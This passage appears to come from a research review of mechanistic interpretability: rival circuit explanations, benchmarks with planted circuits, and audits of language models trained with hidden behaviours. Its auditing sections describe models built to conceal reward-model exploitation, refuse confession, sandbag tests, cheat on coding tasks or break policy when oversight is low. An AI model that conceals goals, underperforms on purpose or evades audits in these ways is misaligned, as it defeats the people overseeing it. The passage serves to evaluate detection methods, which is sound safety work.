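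Like the powerful probes that worried Hewitt and Liang, an alignment map can learn the task by itself, even with interventions. The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but a linear map will miss any variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Researchers have no agreed way to choose between these risks.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two directions that a network uses separately. In a language model, one direction may separate masculine from feminine subjects, while another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine them so that swapping the subject's gender moves the activation along the verb direction. Pythia-1B, a small language model, then seems to contain the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine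 subjects take plural ones. That conclusion isn't credible, because the model doesn't follow the rule without the intervention.

A plausible algorithm is harder to reject. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, replacing its carry with the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, swaps made after rotating the activations did not reliably produce such changes. Sutter and colleagues succeeded with a slightly more flexible map, which also applies a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates. But removing the two dimensions they found lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%.

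Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that compensation by other components could explain why the fall was so small. Their second piece of evidence is a comparison with a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. For that feature, the natural activations already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the addition case, the activations for sums with and without a carry all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and only the swap moved them out of it. The addition experiment therefore fails Craver and colleagues' matching condition. The direction that changes the output may be one that the model uses on other inputs, unlike the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, so showing that it is sometimes active won't expose the problem.

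### What should constrain the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They compare the theorem to an old philosophical argument, associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that even a rock implements almost any program if implementation is defined loosely enough. They are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map tells a researcher how to control the network as if it ran that algorithm. But they deny that every implementation explains what the network does.

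Geiger, Harding and Icard think an explanation should also help predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can say whether the shapes match each other in the same way that the faces do. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If a network uses this method, a map that captures it should also work for the arrows, because the network will put them into the same internal form. There is no reason to expect this of a contrived map. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies in a range when the currency changes.

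With this reply, we still can't tell in advance which maps to allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the answer to differ between kinds of system and task. But the reply does suggest a good experiment, in which researchers fit the map on one kind of input, freeze it, and test it on another. The flexible maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* fail this test, because their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the training sentences did not.

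The addition case is more difficult. Its map worked on sums outside its training data, but these also had two-digit numbers. A harder test would use longer numbers, or numbers written as words. Even that might not be enough, because a map that joins two unrelated directions should keep working wherever the model has both of them. Generalisation tests can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but researchers still need evidence from ordinary runs, such as where the natural activations lie, to show that the network itself connects the two directions.

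A stricter definition of abstraction might also help. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe that researchers have several definitions and don't agree on when to use each. They propose a stronger one that requires the algorithm and the network to match in how they respond to interventions, and also requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to its own piece of the network's computation. How often real cases meet this definition is an open question.

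### Counting the rivals

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine a unique set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. A network might compute this by checking that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" is true.

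Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. They first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and testing whether the rest still computed XOR without error, and they found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose values fitted the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. In the second search, they started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where either one passed every interchange test. They found 159, including at least one for each algorithm.

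The 159 alignments are more troubling than the interpretations from the first search because they passed the causal test. Those interpretations only had to label the activations consistently, without any swap to check them, so their large number is not surprising. But Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Some of the 159 may therefore differ only in where they locate a variable that the network stores more than once.

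The number of rival explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of rivals, though only up to four gates. Language models may therefore have fewer rival explanations, since they have to do many things with the same components. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

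### Two subgraphs for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival explanations in GPT-2, again using the sentences about Mary and John. They searched for groups of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one group, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

This produced two sets that both chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, each about 4% of the total. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either set. On eight other tasks, pairs of sets found in the same way were 91–100% accurate and overlapped by 5–11%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model has many mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that take over after damage.

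That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. A set that succeeds with the rest of the model switched off is sufficient in isolation, but the intact model may not work that way. Another result suggests that the two sets are not independent. Removing the first set from the full model reduced accuracy to 46.2%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either both sets need the 96 connections they share, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

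Other results also suggest a common core. Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times and found 11 connections that appeared in every set, despite the penalty for overlap. Random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connections in common. These 11 connections alone got more than 90% of the sentences right, and just three of them got 86.7%.

The three connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of names it attends to. With nothing left to direct its attention, the head presumably attends equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once, and the circuit would get the right answer by counting. If so, the circuit succeeds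 by a method that the intact model doesn't use, since there the same head makes the right answer less likely.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is unnecessary. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched each group separately, they found accurate sets of connections that included none of the three.

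They also offer a mathematical reason to expect many solutions. Each connection contributes a small amount to the final scores, and there are so many possible subsets of connections that many will add up to nearly the same result. The results don't have to be close, because the task only requires "Mary" to score higher than "John". This suggests that much of the variety comes from the leniency of the test. With another search method, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6% when they only had to get the answer right, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

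### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches a different conclusion from the study by Chen and colleagues, although Jingcheng Niu worked on both. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They tested five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each at four frequency levels and in a mixed control, and ran three searches per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

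The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in some of their connections, but those connections were not specialised in what they did. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above the smallest size, a core shared by most of the frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequency levels also had the effect expected if both used the same representation. Repeated searches at the same frequency gave different circuits too, so much of the variation seems to come from the search. When a circuit can do without any one of several connections, a small difference in the data can change which of them the search keeps.

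To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the circuits for these two rules, but the rules give different answers, so a circuit for one will fail on the other. A harder control would use two methods that always give the same answer, such as computing $V$ and computing $W$. Two circuits that copy tokens by different methods might both work at every frequency, in which case the transfer test would not distinguish them. The evidence from swapped activations is more relevant here, but it doesn't cover differences at particular positions in the text or between features inside a component.

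The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that a search returns one of many possible circuits, and that a small set of connections shared by those circuits accounts for most of the behavior. They disagree about how to describe the remaining connections. The copying results seem better described as one mechanism, whereas the evidence about Mary and John is consistent with one mechanism, several mechanisms, or some circuits that work only in isolation.

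### Three replies to the rivals

*The redundancy may be real.* A model could have several mechanisms for the same task, so an explanation that mentions only one would be incomplete rather than wrong. This is plausible for trained language models, where researchers have independent evidence of backup heads. Redundancy can't explain the perfect alignments with random networks, which have no mechanism for the task.

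*The rivals may be the same explanation at a coarser level.* The algorithms that use $V$ and $W$ differ in detail, but both combine two of the bits and then bring in the third. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test for such equivalence without first stating the shared explanation. They make variants of each model by altering components that its circuit doesn't need. If two models work the same way, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles the first.

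They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their algorithms sorted the numbers, and two counted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. The measure therefore detected similar algorithms as well as exact matches. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 models resembled each other, as did Pythia models, but scores between the two families averaged only 0.13, which fits earlier findings that they use different circuits. For language models, however, the method needs a known circuit to establish which components are safe to alter. If a task has many circuits, the result may depend on which one the researcher found.

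*An explanation may not need to be unique.* Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. The pluralists mentioned earlier would say something similar about different ways of dividing up a network. The comparison with physics works only when the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything that matters. $V$ and $W$ make the same predictions for ordinary inputs, so someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use either. But they make different predictions about what will happen if someone edits the network, and perhaps about what it will learn next.

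### Which safety claims non-uniqueness harms

A claim that a mechanism is present can hold despite many rival explanations if they all include that mechanism. Suppose researchers find five circuits that could explain how a model changes its behaviour during tests, and information about being tested plays the same part in each. Which circuit is right then matters little to the claim that the model uses this information. But if one of the circuits relies only on unusual wording in the prompt, researchers need to test the claim with an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. A match found with a flexible alignment map provides almost no support, because the same method could have found the mechanism in a random network.

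Rival explanations matter least for claims about monitoring. A probe that reliably flags deception under the conditions of use is valuable even if three different algorithms could each explain why it works. The danger is that the probe may detect only one of several processes that produce deception. Developers can check whether the cases it misses share a pattern of activations that differs from the cases it catches.

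Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for claims that a behaviour has been removed. A developer who finds and deletes a circuit for inserting vulnerabilities has removed only one set of connections that can produce the behaviour. Other sets may also produce it, or may come to after a little more training. The developer should search for the circuit again after the deletion, with a penalty for reusing old connections like the one Chen and colleagues used, and should count the behaviour as removed only if repeated searches find nothing.

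The harm is greatest for absence claims, because a harmless algorithm and a dangerous one may fit the same evidence. The earlier auditor tests a backdoored model only on prompts that don't trigger the backdoor. If an algorithm that always writes secure code passes every interchange test between those prompts, so will one that includes the backdoor. A perfect score would therefore give the auditor no reason to prefer the safe algorithm.

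## Tests on models whose mechanism was planted

When several explanations fit the same network, researchers usually can't check which one is right, because nobody knows how the network works. They can instead build a network with a known mechanism and see whether an interpretability method finds it. If they repeat this with many networks, including some without the mechanism, they can calculate two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of networks with the mechanism in which the method finds it. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of networks without the mechanism in which the method reports it. Claims that a mechanism is absent from a new model depend on both rates, since finding nothing is reassuring only if the method would probably have found the mechanism had it been there.

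### Building a circuit into a transformer

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program written in a language called RASP into weights for a transformer that runs it. The researcher therefore knows the circuit exactly. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no features are in superposition. A method that works on a compiled network may therefore fail on a trained one.

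Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to use the compiled network's circuit. They assign each component of the circuit to a component of the new transformer, and train on three objectives together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} .$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second rewards matching the circuit's output after the interchange interventions described in the previous section. The third swaps in activations from another input for components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output, with a weight $w$ that depends on the task. When Gupta and colleagues left out the third term, components outside the circuit often affected the answer, so the planted circuit wasn't the whole mechanism.

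InterpBench contains 86 such networks: 85 implement RASP programs, and one implements a simplified version of the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. To test a method, researchers have it score every connection, then calculate the probability that a random connection from the true circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it. This probability, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. On 16 of the networks, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent. In an earlier comparison that relied on circuits found by hand, neither method was clearly better.

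Even when the mechanism is planted, the right answer is slightly uncertain. Under mean ablation, only components in the planted circuits affected the output, but under zero ablation, other components did too. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

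*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public competition between methods, with one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. It mostly uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, but the circuit track also includes one network with a planted circuit.

In the circuit track, each method proposes circuits $C_k$ that keep different fractions $k$ of the model's connections. If $m$ is the margin by which the right answer beats the alternative, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, the faithfulness of a circuit is

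$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

The benchmark summarises faithfulness across sizes in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk , \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR rewards circuits that favour the right answer strongly, while CMD measures how far they depart from the model's own margin, so lower is better. For the planted circuit, the benchmark uses AUROC instead. Three of the results show why a known answer is useful:

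| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small on Mary and John (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, an approximation that uses gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching every connection gave nearly perfect faithfulness on GPT-2, but on the planted circuit it did worse than random scores. The networks are different, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. Still, the GPT-2 result alone gave no reason to suspect a problem.

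The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which learns one ranking of components meant to work at every circuit size, currently has the highest average CPR, at 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR allows this and add a measure that only counts whether the answer is right. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method beats the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD, and on how much removing a circuit damages its own task while sparing others. The CPR ranking covers only models whose true circuits are unknown, so it can't show which method is better at finding true circuits.

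In the variable track, a method proposes where a model stores a variable and is scored by interchange intervention accuracy. DAS did best of the original methods, and SAE elements did no better than neurons. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that adding nonlinear functions to DAS raised its average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 70% for the country a city is in. But they share Sutter and colleagues' worry that such functions may find variables the model doesn't contain. A method may also miss a variable the model does contain. For the carried one in two-digit addition, DAS averaged 54% in Llama and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, about what chance would give. Without a planted variable, we can't tell from the score whether DAS failed or the models don't use a carry.

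### Auditing models for planted behaviours

Other researchers plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model and ask an auditor to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it, with SAEs among the techniques used. Four audits that mixed techniques can't establish how much the SAEs contributed. That would require many audits that differ only in the tools available.

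In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit as often as necessary. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, hostility to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Each model learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then learned not to confess from either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times per tool, and an audit succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

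With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, in which a second AI wrote many text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool, meaning that it used only the model's inputs and outputs. The five white-box tools, which examine or change activations, helped on one of the four kinds of model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same weaker training, and after the stronger training they reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

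SAEs sometimes helped. In one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 audits to 8 by pointing it to features about AI governance, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. In other cases the agent missed the evidence it was given. An SAE showed features for the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, yet the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore measure what a tool and an auditor achieve together, and a better auditor might get more from the same tool.

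Black-box tools also have an advantage if the model will explain itself when asked the right way. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as violating a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

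Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new case $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the best achievable accuracy satisfies

$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)} .$$

A white-box tool can help only if it gives the auditor information about the decision that the transcript and explanation don't. When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that use gradients to estimate each input's influence improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and reading predictions from middle layers gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected the prompt's contents rather than which parts of it determined the decision.

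Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so its results give detection rates but no false-alarm rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless decoys. One team trained five models, two that deliberately underperformed on tests and three harmless ones with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team, using transcripts, prompts and probes, missed one of the underperforming models and flagged all three harmless ones. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them. When the second team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but an auditor who is good at finding planted behaviours may also report them where there are none.

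### Whether the results transfer

The main objection to these tests is that a planted mechanism may be simpler than one that develops in ordinary training, or easier to separate from the rest of the network. Julian Minder and colleagues found that training on a narrow topic leaves traces in a model's activations that simple tools can read. Mixing unrelated data into the training made those tools less successful.

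In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Which training method made the quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model, but the quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the data from the model's original training. It was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Since working a quirk into the original data is closer to how unwanted behaviours normally arise, success rates on the usual planted models are probably too optimistic.

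Black-box results depend on training too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models with planted biases mentioned the bias and how often a black-box audit found it. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

Gupta and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues reply that easy tests are still informative, because a method that fails on a simple planted mechanism is unlikely to succeed on a complicated natural one. This is a good defence of negative results, but it assumes that planted mechanisms are easier in every way that matters. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, which may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't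 need to reason about it in writing, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning, as they might in a natural case. The argument also doesn't support positive results, which an absence claim needs.

Another response is to make planted models more realistic. The weights of one InterpBench network are distributed much more like those of a normally trained network than those of a compiled one, and ablating the components that ACDC rejects has similar effects on the InterpBench and normally trained networks. For language models, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which will most resemble future systems. A developer who does this should report the worst detection rate as well as the average. Small networks that learned their mechanism in ordinary training, and that researchers have fully analysed, avoid the objection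 but are even further from language models in size.

### What it means to find nothing

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a developer tests a method on 100 models with a planted hidden goal and 100 without one. The method raises an alarm on 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, so its detection rate $d$ is 80% and its false-alarm rate $a$ is 10%. The developer then applies it to a new model and finds nothing. If the probability of a hidden goal was $p$ before the test, it is now

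$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)} .$$

With $p$ at 10%, this is $0.02/(0.02+0.81)$, or about 2.4%. The result is useful evidence, but it depends on the detection rate being the same for a goal that nobody planted. If natural goals are harder to find, the same clean result is worth less:

| Detection rate for natural goals | Probability of a hidden goal after finding nothing |
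|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the method raises an alarm equally often whether or not there is a goal, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that there is one. In the other rows, the probability after a clean result also depends on the starting probability. If the starting probability were 50%, a clean result would lower it to 18% with a detection rate of 80%, and to 44% with a detection rate of 30%.

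False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence. If the method flagged half of the harmless models, finding nothing would reduce the probability from 10% to 4.3% rather than 2.4%. The developer would also have to investigate many harmless models and might start to dismiss alarms, which would lower the detection rate in practice.

An 80% detection rate is less certain when it comes from a small test. If a test found 8 of 10 planted goals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. If the true rate were 44%, finding no hidden goal in a model would leave a 6.5% chance that it had one.

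A second method helps only if it finds goals that the first one misses. If two independent methods with the original error rates both found nothing, the probability would fall to about 0.5%. But methods may well fail on the same models. In AuditBench, the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession were hard for every tool, with an average success rate of 22.2%. The developer should therefore measure how often the whole set of methods misses a planted goal, rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

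## Small networks explained in full, and proofs about their behaviour

Some small networks learned their mechanisms in ordinary training but are simple enough for researchers to check every input. They show how complete an explanation can get under the best conditions. The main example is modular addition, in which totals wrap around at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2.

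In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign as input, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so it is easy to check the network's accuracy on all of them, but harder to work out how it gets its answers.

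### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It represents a number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $\alpha = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The second number, $b$, has the angle $\beta = w_k b$. The network combines the two using the standard identities

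$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(\alpha+\beta) &= \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,\\
\sin(\alpha+\beta) &= \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta .
\end{aligned}$$

A candidate answer $c$ has the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, and its score is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma .$$

This score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

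The sum 8 + 6 on a clock shows the steps. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866, and 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give

$$\begin{aligned}
\cos &= (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.866)(0) = 0.5,\\
\sin &= (-0.866)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.866 .
\end{aligned}$$

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, while 3 scores 0.866 and 8 scores −1.

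With 113 numbers on a single circle, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong answer would score about 1.4.

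### The evidence of 2023

If the network works with angles, its activations should rise and fall regularly as the input numbers increase. Nanda and colleagues found this pattern throughout the network. The initial vectors for the numbers had large components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Neuron activations along these directions closely followed the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, as the explanation requires.

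Ablations also supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been adding noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

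The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. They trained this network on 30% of the pairs, and its accuracy on the others stayed low for thousands of passes through the data before rising sharply to nearly 100%. They measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. These measures showed the general method developing gradually from about pass 1,400, long before accuracy on new pairs jumped at around pass 9,400. They therefore revealed a coming change that behavioural tests missed. But the measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

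### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure the clock and reported that similar networks learn a different one. The paper's networks added two numbers modulo 59. In some of them, the attention heads gave every token the same fixed weight, so the heads could add information about the two numbers but not multiply it.

These networks seemed to average the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210°. All pairs that add up to 2 have their averages on the line through the centre from 30° to 210°. Doubling either of those angles gives 60°, or 2 o'clock. The regions around such lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the procedure its name. It fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 have different answers, 2 and 4,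 but both averages are at the centre. The pizza score therefore has an extra factor that shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides:

$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Both kinds of network were perfectly accurate, so Zhong and colleagues needed other ways to tell them apart. They checked whether the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means that distance explains all the variation, their typical pizza network measured 0.17 and their typical clock network 0.85. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each number's vector. Averaging treats the two vectors alike, and the responses matched almost perfectly in the pizza network (99%) but not in the clock network (33%). When they kept only one circle of the pizza network at a time, the pizza formula explained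 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used circles at all, as did 6–12% of the deeper ones. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### How later work changed the account

Neither account explained how the MLP manages to double an angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron responds most strongly to a particular angle and contributes to the output at twice that angle. Adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. With enough neurons, the total approaches an integral that has the right form:

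$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0,\, \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right)\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

They also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in a supposed pizza network's scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency on our 12-hour clock moves 10 and 4 to one point and 11 and 5 to another, so the network can distinguish pairs that the pizza method confuses. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they contributed little to the answers.

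In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the two procedures are nearly the same. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from the original study and examined groups of neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc produced by adding two points on a circle, as the pizza account predicts. They found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks. They also prove that the clock's representation cannot occur at this stage under certain conditions that their networks almost always met. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed a single, more abstract description based on the Chinese remainder theorem, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers until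 only one fits them all.

Researchers have revised their explanations of the individual steps, but every revision has kept the broad claim that these networks place numbers on circles and add up waves of a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas, and the loss rose by only 3%, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found that simpler formulas fit neurons in the first layer better. So an explanation can pass demanding ablation tests on a network with just 12,769 possible inputs and still be wrong about how the network carries out a step. A safety claim that depends on such a detail needs more support than one that depends only on the broad claim.

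### Using an explanation to prove something

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test. They used an explanation to write a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and returns a number that its accuracy cannot fall below:

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M .$$

The program's calculation, together with a proof that this inequality always holds, proves the bound. A better explanation should give a tighter bound, a shorter proof, or both. A false explanation can only produce a weak bound, because the program uses the worst case for whatever the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets every unexplained part to its most harmful value.

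The method was tested on 151 one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The explanation is that a single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies whichever number it attends to most. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would also prove its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but the calculation is long.

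A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix those numbers, so the program doesn't need to check the mixed sequences. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

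| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | About 2 million | 34.9% |

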